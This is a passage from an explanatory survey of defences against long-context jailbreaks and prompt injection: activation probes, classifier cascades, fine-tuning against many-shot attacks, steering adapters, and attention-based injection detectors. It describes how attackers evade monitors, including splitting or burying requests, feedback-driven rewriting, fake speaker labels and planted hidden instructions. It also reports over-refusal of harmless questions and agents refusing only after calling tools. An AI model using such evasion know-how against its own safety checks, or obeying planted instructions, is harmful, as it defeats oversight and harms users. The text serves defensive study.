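A more direct remedy is to train on long inputs. An attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks when trained only on short inputs, but only 1.3% when its training data included long inputs. So attention probes can handle long inputs if they learn from enough long examples, presumably because this training greatly increases the weight they give harmful tokens relative to other tokens.

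This made training 22 times as expensive. The activations no longer fitted in the memory of the accelerator chips, so the team had to build a system to move them in and out. The cost per user request is unchanged, so a company with millions of users could easily afford the extra training cost once. But developers train many probes before they choose one, which is much harder if each attempt costs 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each main design from different random starting points, and an automated search tried about 2,500 designs.

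The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that also take maxima over tokens. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless inputs. These results are weaker evidence that training on short inputs is enough, because the search scored designs partly on long inputs.

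### Every long attack was in one piece

Each of these long attacks had the harmful request in a single place. The study shows that a probe can find an intact request among a million tokens, which most of the guardrails described earlier could not do among 30,000 words. It doesn't show what happens if an attacker spreads the request over three repositories. A probe with a ten-token window can detect such a request only if the model has combined the parts and the result appears in the activations of those ten tokens.

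Kramár and colleagues also tested generated dialogues that begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of them, and Flash missed 14%. The training data contained only 41 such dialogues, which may explain much of the probe's difficulty. This test comes slightly closer to requiring a classifier to piece together an attack from several turns, but the classifier still didn't have to, because the dialogues end with openly malicious requests.

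### Reading only the last token

The probes above score every token. A simpler design reads one activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. That token can draw on the whole input through attention, so in principle a single reading could detect a request scattered across the input, with no per-token scores to combine.

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested this design on three open models. He trained probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. He then tested them on new harmful requests, both unaltered and wrapped in standard jailbreak templates, and on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming.

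| Share flagged (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| The same requests, wrapped | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless questions | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

An operator can't fix this by lowering the threshold, because the probes already flag far too many harmless questions. Larger probes didn't help much either. When Doda made the probe's internal layer 16 times as wide, detection of wrapped requests rose by 6 points on Llama and by less than 1 on Mistral, and fell by 8 on OLMo3.

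Doda then ran the same probes at earlier tokens. He could locate the original request in 279 of the wrapped requests that the probes had missed. In all 279, the probe gave a high score somewhere within the original request and a low score at the end of the prompt. He concludes that evidence of harm appears during prefill but has faded from the last token's activation, at least in the form this probe detects.

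His own results qualify that conclusion. When he took the highest score over all tokens, the probes flagged every jailbreak but also every harmless question in XSTest. On Llama, harmless questions had an average peak score of 0.998. A high score somewhere in a harmful request is therefore weak evidence, since harmless requests contain equally high scores. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may mean little. Similarly, in the Gemini results, a probe trained with attention weights but evaluated with a maximum flagged 44% of long harmless inputs.

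To use the order of the activations as well as their height, Doda fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain values. For a prompt with activations $z_1,\dots,z_T$, reduced to 64 numbers each, the score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\right]$$

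A positive score means the harmful model fits the sequence better. This method caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless questions, a large improvement on both measures. But jailbreak templates are much longer than the questions in XSTest, and the test included no harmless prompts of similar length and style, so some of the gain could come from recognising long, elaborate prompts. Doda leaves tests that control for length to later work and presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a detector ready for use.

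Dividing by $T$ also brings dilution back. Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful passage adds 2 to the bracket and each harmless token subtracts 0.5. The score is $+0.33$ with 200 harmless tokens but $-0.475$ with 9,900, so the method misses the attack in the longer input.

### Adding tokens to read from

A developer can also add a few tokens to give the probe a better place to read the model's activations. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, use the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Safety training teaches a model to refuse immediately after this marker, and they argue that information about harm is therefore concentrated in the activations there.

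Their method periodically copies the model's current state during the answer, adds the marker to the copy, and runs a linear probe on the resulting activation. If the score is low, it discards the copy and the answer continues. Otherwise, it stops the answer. Each check reuses the computations stored for the earlier text, so it takes about as much work as writing one more token, or 25 milliseconds in their measurements. Checking every 25 tokens would therefore add about 4% to the work of writing the answer. A separate guardrail of similar size took nearly half a second to check an answer of 10,000 tokens.

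To test the method, Zhang and colleagues wrote the start of a harmful answer into the model's turn and checked whether the system would stop it. The probe stopped nearly 100% of these answers on several open models, even after 2,500 tokens of harmful text. Without the probe, the models almost never refused once the harmful text reached about a hundred tokens. On eight sets of harmless questions with Gemma 2 9B, the probe stopped at most 1.8% of the answers in any set.

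The experiment used short prompts and long answers, so it doesn't show whether the added marker would gather evidence from a harmful line buried in a 900,000-token input. It also suggests that judging the prompt alone may not be enough. In an analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt and separated as the answer grew. The analysis projected the activations onto two dimensions, which can hide a separation that exists in the full activations. Still, the result is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that some attacks became detectable only after the model had started to respond.

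Another option is to append a short instruction that asks the model to classify the user's message, as Anthropic's suffix probe does during prefill. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, a paper from the security company Zenity, David and Fomin (2026) tested which part of the instruction helps. They trained probes on three open models using 12 of 13 datasets, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this until each dataset had been left out once. This test is demanding, and it resembles real use, where probes also face attacks unlike those in their training data.

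Their measure is AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. The table shows the change in AUC, in percentage points, compared with a probe that reads the prompt without a suffix.

| Instruction added after the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Request to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
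| Classify as "A" or "B" | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as "malicious" or "benign" | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking the model for a classification helped even when the labels were meaningless. David and Fomin suggest that the request makes the model represent different kinds of attack more similarly, so a probe trained on some of them can detect the others. Meaningful labels seemed to help more when the false alarm rate was capped at 1%, though David and Fomin describe that result as noisy.

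Adding a suffix produces modest, uneven gains. The "malicious or benign" suffix improved results for 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, with the largest gains where the original probe was weakest. However, the request to read carefully lowered the AUC on one dataset from 83 to 63. Probes that combine many tokens, including attention and MultiMax probes, also benefited on average, but the best wording depended on the probe.

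The classification suffix is 29 tokens long, which is negligible next to a long document. However, the benchmarks consist of chat prompts, and David and Fomin don't report a test on long inputs. A probe at the end of a suffix relies on attention to carry the evidence to that position, so filler could weaken it just as it weakens a guardrail's verdict. The datasets include prompt injections as well as jailbreaks, so this is one of the few probe studies with some bearing on attacks by outsiders.

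### Probes under attack

Testing a probe on a fixed set of attacks shows little about how it would perform against an attacker who changes the prompt until it works. Kramár and colleagues made a first attempt to measure this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as a story that contained the request. They used a grader to check the model's answers and exclude rewrites that had lost their harmful purpose.

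The selected probe missed 42.5% of these prompts, about five times its rate on the original kind of attack, while Flash missed 20.7%. On jailbreaks that were already public, the probe missed only 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. A developer who tested only public jailbreaks would conclude that the probe was safer.

Kramár and colleagues call this adaptive red-teaming, but the final dataset contains single rewrites that used no feedback from the probe. They had first built an attacker that received the result of each attempt and could try up to ten times. On average it did no better than an attacker who made the first attempt afresh each time. Repetition alone is powerful, though. If each attempt on some request had a 26% chance of success, which was the average rate for their best rewriting prompt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

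$$1-(1-0.26)^{10}\approx 95\%$$

The real figure would be lower, because some requests get through easily and others never do, however the user rewrites them. But an operator who allows unlimited retries can't rely on the single-attempt rate.

Feedback made a much larger difference in Blandfort and Graham (2025), *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*. They attacked a probe that detects high-stakes conversations, where a lot could go wrong or right. The probe had a respectable AUC of 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets. The attacker, a language model, had no access to the probe's internals. After each batch of examples, it received feedback on which ones had fooled the probe, with a brief explanation.

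When GPT-5 tried to write high-stakes conversations that the probe would miss, its success rate rose from 8% in the first batch to 64% in the second half of the run. When it tried to trigger false alarms, its success rate rose from 20% to 88%. Three weaker attackers did much worse in most comparisons, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B hardly improved. A probe that withstands attacks by a weak model may therefore fail quickly against a strong one.

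Feedback helped here and not in the Gemini study because Blandfort and Graham's attacker had an easier task. It could write about any high-stakes subject, so once it found a weakness it could exploit it repeatedly. The Gemini attacker had to get an answer to a specific harmful request, and had to get past the model's refusals as well as the monitor. Blandfort and Graham also used another language model to decide which conversations were really high-stakes, and they disagreed with some of its labels. The exact failure rates are therefore uncertain, but labelling errors can't easily explain a rise from 8% to 64% within one run.

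An ordinary user learns less than this attacker did, because a service normally returns only an answer or a refusal, without a score or an explanation. Each refusal still shows that an attempt failed. Operators can limit what attackers learn by restricting repeated attempts and suspending accounts, and neither measure depends on how good the probe is.

Other defences have these problems too. Kramár and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues on jailbreaks and prompt injections, for the finding that attackers who know a defence can get past most existing guardrails. Kramár and colleagues say their own methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

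### A cascade with two thresholds

Probes and language models make different mistakes, and a probe costs so little that an operator can use both. In a cascade, the probe scores every prompt, and only the doubtful ones go to a language model. The version in the Gemini study has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

- if the probe's score is at or below $\tau_1$, the prompt passes
- if the score is at or above $\tau_2$, the system flags the prompt
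- if the score lies between them, the language model decides

With thresholds of $-1$ and $+3$, for instance, the cascade passes a prompt that scores $-4$ and flags one that scores $+5$, without running the language model on either. It sends a prompt that scores $+1$ to the language model. If the language model handles a share $f$ of the prompts, and these are of average length, the cascade uses about $f$ times as much compute as running the language model on every prompt.

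To choose the thresholds, the team started with a cascade that sent every prompt to the language model. It then let the probe decide more of the prompts, working inwards from the most extreme scores at both ends of the probe's range. Each step saves calls to the language model and may change the number of errors. Some steps reduce errors, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong. The team found the best thresholds for every budget of language model calls by always taking the step, from either end, that adds the fewest errors per call saved.

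The best cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If those prompts were of average length, a fiftieth of the cost would imply a share of 2%, so the saving is large but its exact size is unclear. The error bars are also wide, and the team compared the cascades on the test data, which probably makes the best one look slightly better than it is.

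Mixing two policies at random, for example by sending a random half of some group of prompts to Flash, can also help an operator meet a budget exactly. Kramár and colleagues warn that this is a security risk, because an attacker could repeat the same prompt until it got through by chance. The cascade with the lowest error never needs random mixing.

A cascade can't catch an attack that the probe scores below $\tau_1$, because the language model never receives it, even if it could have recognised the attack. The red-teaming results suggest that an attacker may be able to get a prompt below this threshold with some effort. For long inputs, the second classifier must also work at that length. Flash-Lite missed 55% of the long attacks, so an operator who chose it as the cheap second stage would let through many attacks that the probe had correctly flagged.

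### Anthropic's production system

The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a cascade with a single threshold. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange, including the answer as the model writes it. If the score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues then combine the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

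The second classifier therefore doesn't automatically overrule the probe. For example, if the threshold is zero, a probe score of $+6$ and a classifier score of $-5$ combine to $+1.05$, so the system refuses. In the two-threshold cascade, the language model's classification would have replaced the probe's.

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to fail on different attacks. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, their scores were less correlated than those of two classifiers of different sizes. The Haiku classifier let through fewer attacks when combined with a probe than when combined with another classifier, even though the two classifiers together cost more. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks, close to the rate for the Haiku classifier alone, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

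From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the company ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in every 110 exchanges that the probe flagged. That many false alarms are acceptable when a flag only triggers a second check.

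The system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, and 8 times less than a cascade of two separate classifiers. Two changes account for all of the eightfold saving. In the earlier cascade, a small language model screened all traffic and used 77% of the compute, and about 10% of exchanges went on to the larger model. The new system screens traffic with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and sends only 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

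| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. It didn't yield detailed answers to all eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of any system they evaluated, but one success in 198,000 attempts is too few to rank the system above the other two exchange classifiers. If it were only as robust as they are, red-teamers would still have found at most one vulnerability about half the time. The result suggests that the company cut the cost sharply without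 an obvious loss of security.

There is little evidence on how well probes work on long inputs. The Gemini study tested very long inputs, but the requests in them were intact. In its offline comparison of probes and classifiers, Anthropic cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of the length of the Gemini tests. Anthropic also had skilled red-teamers attack its production system. They could use reconstruction attacks, but the results don't show how long their prompts were. Neither study measures how often a probe catches a request scattered through several hundred thousand tokens.

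The two companies' false alarm rates also aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's system screens for conversations that give help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few ordinary conversations resemble these. Google's probe must distinguish cyberattacks from everyday programming, and it flagged 0.7% of short harmless coding prompts. That is 14 times Anthropic's refusal rate and would be far too high if every flag led to a refusal.

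### How many flags are real?

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% leaves an operator with more false alarms than attacks if attacks are rare enough. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a system catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless prompts. A million prompts then contain 100 attacks, of which the system flags 95. It also flags about 500 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. The share of flags that are real is

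$$\frac{95}{95+500}\approx 16\%$$

Catching every attack would raise the share of flags that are real attacks only to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.005% instead would raise it to 66%. If one input in a million were an attack, rather than one in 10,000, only about one flag in 500 would be real. On long inputs, the selected Gemini probe caught 97% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless inputs. At one attack in 10,000 inputs, fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be real, which is another reason to use such a probe as the first stage of a cascade.

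How an operator should respond to a flag depends on how often flags are wrong. A mistaken refusal only slightly inconveniences a harmless user, so 500 in a million prompts may be tolerable. But suspending an account after a single flag would punish the wrong person five times out of six.

Repeated flags are much stronger evidence than a single flag if the errors are independent. In the example, an attack is 1,900 times as likely as a harmless prompt to trigger a flag (0.95 divided by 0.0005). Suppose the system flags two prompts from one user, and either both are attacks or both are harmless. The odds of an attack rise from 1:9,999 to about 0.19:1 after the first flag and 361:1 after the second, a probability of 99.7%. But a toxicologist's harmless prompts tend to set off the same classifier for the same reason, so her second flag adds little evidence. An operator who suspended accounts after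 two flags would still suspend hers along with the attackers', and would need a person to read the conversations to tell them apart.

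## Can the model be made to keep refusing in a long context?

Classifiers and probes are useful because a model's own refusals can fail. A developer can also try to make the refusals more reliable by training the model, adding text to the prompt or changing the model's activations as it runs. Anil and colleagues tried training and added prompt text against many-shot jailbreaking, and their results on training were discouraging.

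In ordinary safety training, supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers of its own, both raised $C$ in the power law. This made a harmful answer less likely after a short prompt, but neither method lowered the exponent $\alpha$. Training models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless reply, also raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ nearly unchanged. None of this training much changed $K$, the floor that could limit the attack at any length.

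Suppose training doubles $C$ and $K$ is zero. An attacker who used to need $n$ examples now needs $m$, where

$$2C\,m^{-\alpha} = C\,n^{-\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = 2^{1/\alpha}\,n$$

With the earlier assumed value of $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling $C$ quadruples the number of examples an attacker needs, say from 256 to 1,024, or 128,000 tokens at 125 tokens each. Halving $\alpha$ alone, to 0.25, would instead square the original 256, giving 65,536 examples or about 8 million tokens. Doubling $C$ protects a model less if $\alpha$ is large, and Anil and colleagues found larger values of $\alpha$ in larger models. An attacker can also undo some of the increase by adding a second jailbreak, which reduced the number of examples needed in their tests.

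### Training that flattened the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a better result by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 prompts. Some contained 8 to 65 examples of an assistant answering harmful questions or insulting the user, followed by a proper reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

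They combined this with input cleaning. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and an operator can strip these markers from the user's input. An attacker can make up other labels for the speakers instead, so the researchers tested cleaning against attacks with random labels. Half of the attack prompts in the training data also had such labels.

The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the model's answer appropriate after 48 harmful examples (28 in the third set). The training data included other examples from the first set and the insults, but none from the second or third set.

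| Appropriate answers (%) | No defence | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Cleaning alone stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but this probably won't carry over to stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model was too small to interpret the made-up labels. On Claude 2.0, changing the labels had if anything made the attack stronger.

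Fine-tuning also changed the slope of the curve, so that on three of the four sets further examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the first set they still did, and the researchers project that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. An attack of that length would fit in the model's context window, though the researchers say it would not. They give the window as 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran the same model on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The projection is also crude, because with cleaning alone the original model had already passed the supposed danger point at 48 examples and still gave appropriate answers 99% of the time. Only a test on longer prompts would show whether the attack starts to work again.

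Training changed the slope here but not in the earlier work. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up labels, since training without them didn't generalise. Prompt length may matter too. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested on no more examples than the model had seen in training. If a model learns to resist mainly at the lengths it was trained on, developers would have to train on very long attacks, which is expensive.

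The fine-tuning did little damage to ordinary in-context learning. In one test, the model still labeled each digit in a string as even or odd as well as before, when it had to infer the task from up to 64 examples without instructions. Its scores on a standard conversation benchmark didn't change significantly, and it refused fewer harmless requests that sound alarming. But in long harmless chats, Claude preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%, apparently because the style had changed.

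### Why a system prompt loses force

Operators who can't retrain a model can add text to its prompt. Anil and colleagues placed a warning before and after a prompt with 205 harmful examples, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Placing examples of refusals only before the prompt reduced the rate to 54%. Anil and colleagues didn't measure how the warning affects harmless requests. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes a similar defence, a single fixed safety example that needs no training or access to the model's parameters.

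Most operators put their instructions in a system prompt, a text at the start of the context, but its influence can fade. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and used simple programs to check whether each copy still followed its prompt. Over eight rounds, Llama 2 (70B) and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions, and Llama 2 even began to follow the other copy's instructions.

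A likely explanation is that the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the context grows. The formula used earlier for a harmful passage applies equally to a system prompt. If a system prompt of 100 tokens has an advantage of $g = 3$, it gets 67% of the attention against 1,000 tokens of other text, but only 3% against 65,536. But in one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, Li and colleagues found that the system prompt's share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Text from outside may therefore weaken a system prompt more than the model's own text does, which would help an attacker who can paste in a whole book. However, Li and colleagues showed only that the drop in attention and the drift occur together, and they tested instructions on matters such as language and format, not safety.

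### A push at every token

A developer can avoid depending on a distant instruction by changing the computation at every token. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, published in September, describe two ways to do this with small add-ons to a frozen model. One version adds a vector to the activation $h_t$ at each token and layer:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \gamma\,\big[f_C(h_t) - f_K(h_t)\big], \qquad f(h) = \max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)\,v$$

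The score $w \cdot h + b$ has the same form as a linear probe's, but here it sets the size of the push in the direction $v$. $f_C$ and $f_K$ each have their own learned $w$, $b$ and $v$, and $\gamma$ sets the overall strength. In a made-up two-dimensional example, $f_C$ has a score of 3 and the direction $(1, 0)$, while $f_K$ has a score of 1 and the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. At $\gamma = 1$, the adapter adds $3(1, 0) - 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, -0.8)$.

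The other version is a low-rank adapter, a small correction to the matrices that produce each attention layer's output. The model applies these matrices to every token, so the correction also applies to every token. On Qwen3.5-4B, the main model in the study, the adapter has about 426,000 parameters, roughly one for every 11,000 in the model.

To train the adapters, Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of the values those models should have. Training adjusted only the adapters, to make the model better at predicting these texts. None of the texts contained a jailbreak or a harmful request. The researchers had first trained adapters on refused requests and successful jailbreaks, but those adapters worked poorly on unfamiliar attacks.

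The subtracted part, $f_K$, comes from a second set of texts, which Claude wrote in the same way from a handbook that covers careful work and has no ethical content. Training on these texts alone made the model easier to jailbreak. Subtracting their effect should remove what the two sets share, such as style and format, and leave what is specific to the constitution.

To test the adapters at different lengths, the team inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses before a jailbreak. Without any defence, Qwen resisted 44.8% of the attacks with no filler, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens and 35.9% with the full 65,536. System prompts, which the team placed before the book, helped at first, but their benefit shrank as the filler grew, until the model did worse with one than without. Lowet and Kurzeja report that the adapters remained effective at every length, though they plot these results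 without giving the numbers. An older method, refusal steering, also remained effective. It computes a vector from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then adds that same vector at every token.

Two different interventions applied at every token both kept working as the context grew, which supports the explanation based on distance. The push is present at the last tokens, where the model starts its answer, so it doesn't have to get there through attention. But the comparison put system prompts at a disadvantage, because an operator could repeat the instruction after the user's text, much as Anil and colleagues did with their warning. The length test also used only one family of jailbreaks, because filler alone had large effects on the others.

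### What the adapters cost

The next table gives approximate results for short prompts and conversations, calculated from the changes that Lowet and Kurzeja report. The last column averages three training runs of the low-rank version. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a failed prompt, while Crescendo and ActorAttack build up to the harmful request over many turns.

| Share (%) | No defence | Safety system prompt | Refusal steering | Adapter |
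|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak succeeds | 56 | 36 | 22 | 1 |
| Best of 75 random variants succeeds | 76 | 16 | 24 | 13 |
| PAIR succeeds | 44 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| Crescendo succeeds | 99 | 96 | 91 | 75 |
| ActorAttack succeeds | 95 | 90 | 88 | 59 |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 5 | 10 | 15 | 24 |

The adapter does best against every attack, but it also refuses almost a quarter of the harmless questions. The three runs refused between 12% and 40% of them, and the run that best resisted the conversational attacks refused the most harmless questions. Part of the protection therefore probably comes from the model refusing more of everything.

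Other abilities got worse too. The model solved about 25% of programming tasks, down from 46%, and its accuracy in calling software tools fell from 78% to 64%. General knowledge and school mathematics dropped by only a few points. The version that adds vectors to the activations lost less on programming, about 8 points, but its results were inconsistent. Three runs of the same recipe let through 44%, 26% and 5% of the fixed jailbreaks.

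Lowet and Kurzeja call these side effects moderate. They would be too severe for a coding assistant if the adapter ran at full strength for everyone, but an operator can change $\gamma$ without retraining and could raise it only in sessions that a probe has flagged. A false alarm would then make the assistant somewhat worse for a while instead of ending the conversation.

The study didn't test many-shot jailbreaking, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Each harmful example in that attack pushes the model towards harmful answers, whereas filler text about horses doesn't. An adapter might only raise $C$, as ordinary safety training does, in which case enough examples would still overcome it. The study also covered only models of up to about 8 billion parameters, and the effects were smaller and more variable on the other three model families than on Qwen. It also didn't compare the adapters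 with training the whole model on similar texts, and developers who already do that may gain less from adapters.

### When an agent refuses too late

For agents, the timing of a refusal also matters. Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding the context made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more often and Grok 4 Fast less often. A small share of refusals came only after the agent had called at least one tool, and on Grok 4 Fast that share rose as the context grew. The tools in this experiment were simulated, but a real agent might have looked up a victim's address or sent the first of several messages before refusing.

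A rising refusal rate does not necessarily mean that safety training is working. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks fell by half at 200,000 tokens, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 was steadier, though it completed slightly more of the harmful tasks with up to 50,000 tokens of padding than with none. Operators testing a defence on long inputs therefore have to count completed harmful actions as well as refusals, and run harmless tasks of the same length.

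### An attacker who changes the attack

Crescendo and ActorAttack, which adjust each message to the model's last reply, still succeeded more often than not against the adapter, though neither was designed to defeat it. Lowet and Kurzeja didn't test an attacker who can inspect the adapter and optimise a prompt against it. They consider such an attacker outside their scope because the adapter is meant for models that users can reach only through an API. A user running an open model would have little need for such a prompt, since they could just leave the adapter out.

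Ackerman and Panickssery's attackers adapted even less. They switched to made-up labels when the operator removed the real ones, but always used the kind of attack that the model had been trained on. A user whose request is refused could combine the examples with another jailbreak, or drop them and bury a single request in harmless text. The fine-tuning data did not train the model to handle a buried request.

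A model also has to recognise a request as harmful before it can refuse, and the models that Fu and colleagues tested were much worse at this when the request was split into pieces. A stronger tendency to refuse won't help if the model combines the pieces without recognising that the whole request is harmful. It also won't help against an outsider's instruction to forward invoices, unless the model can recognise that the instruction came from the document and not from the user.

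## Can attention show which part of a long document is giving orders?

A misuse classifier may find nothing to flag when a line in a contract gets an assistant to forward an office worker's invoices. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the defence *PISanitizer*, tested planted instructions as innocent as a request to name the river that runs through London. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites news reports about scientists who hid lines in white or tiny type in their papers, telling AI reviewers to give a high score. To catch such attacks, a defender has to find text that works as an instruction, whatever its subject, in a document where only the user should be giving instructions.

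### Detectors built for short texts

One kind of detector gives a language model a task with a known answer, such as repeating a code word, followed by the document. If the model doesn't give the answer, it has presumably followed an instruction in the document instead. DataSentinel uses a model fine-tuned for this test. Meta's Prompt Guard is a classifier trained to recognise attacks from their text.

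Geng and colleagues tested DataSentinel and Prompt Guard on tasks with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. DataSentinel flagged every document, clean or attacked. Prompt Guard flagged no clean documents but missed 50% to 99% of attacks, depending on the task. Dilution can explain Prompt Guard's misses, but DataSentinel's false alarms probably have another cause. After thousands of tokens, a model may fail to repeat the code word even when the document contains no planted instruction.

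*Attention Tracker* (2024) describes a detector that uses the model's attention instead. When a planted instruction takes effect, some attention heads shift their attention from the user's instruction to the planted one. The method selects the heads that show this most clearly, using a small set of generated examples, and computes a focus score for each:

$$\text{focus} = \frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)}$$

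Here $A(I)$ is the last token's attention to the user's instruction and $A(D)$ is its attention to the document. The detector flags the input if the average focus over the selected heads is below a threshold.

A long document lowers the focus score even when the document is clean. Suppose the user's instruction has 20 tokens, each with 50 times the weight of an ordinary document token. With a clean document of 200 tokens, the focus is 83%. If 20 of those tokens belong to a planted instruction and have 100 times the ordinary weight, the focus falls to 31%, so a threshold of 50% separates the two cases. But a clean document of 10,000 tokens has a focus of only 9%, and planting the same instruction in it lowers the focus to 8%. The old threshold would flag every document of this length, and a new one would have to separate 9% from 8%.

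Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found this kind of failure in agents. On short prompts, Attention Tracker ranked an attack as more suspicious than a harmless input 97% of the time, averaged over five small models. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to read bank records and messages, the figure was 57%, against 50% for guessing. They could test only 51 AgentDojo examples because of memory limits, so the exact figure is uncertain.

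Length may not be the only problem. In one of the models, Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of heads paid more attention to the user's instruction during AgentDojo attacks, the opposite of what Attention Tracker assumes. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier that could use shifts in either direction. It ranked AgentDojo inputs correctly 94% of the time when trained on AgentDojo examples, but only 62% to 65% of the time when trained on other data.

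Defences that don't rely on a separate verdict can also fail on long documents. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama fine-tuned to ignore instructions in text marked as data. Liu and colleagues report that attacks on the 8-billion-parameter version succeeded at most 1% of the time on three benchmarks with short inputs. They then planted instructions that seemed to come from someone in authority, such as a conference organiser, in papers, résumés, code changes and email threads of up to tens of thousands of tokens. These attacks succeeded 78% of the time against the same model.

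The benchmark's additional tests suggest that newer models remain vulnerable. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B. Planted instructions worked better in the middle or at the end of a document than at the beginning. In the haystack study, however, a user's buried harmful request worked best at the beginning. Moving the user's request after the document may therefore make both attacks harder, but it doesn't remove the planted instruction. In *MINE* (2026), a defence that repeats the user's request after the document let through 16% of attacks on shorter inputs and 40% on longer ones.

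### A helper that obeys on purpose

PISanitizer is meant to remove the planted instruction before the main model processes the document. It uses a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the tests, as a helper. The operator gives the helper the document and tells it to follow any instructions in the text. The helper does not receive the user's request, so its attention should concentrate on those instructions rather than on passages that merely contain the answer.

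The helper generates a single token. The method then extracts the attention weight from that token to each document token, in every head of every layer. If $a_k^{lh}$ is the weight on document token $k$ from head $h$ in layer $l$, and each layer has $H$ heads, the token's score is

$$s_k = \max_l \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_k^{lh}$$

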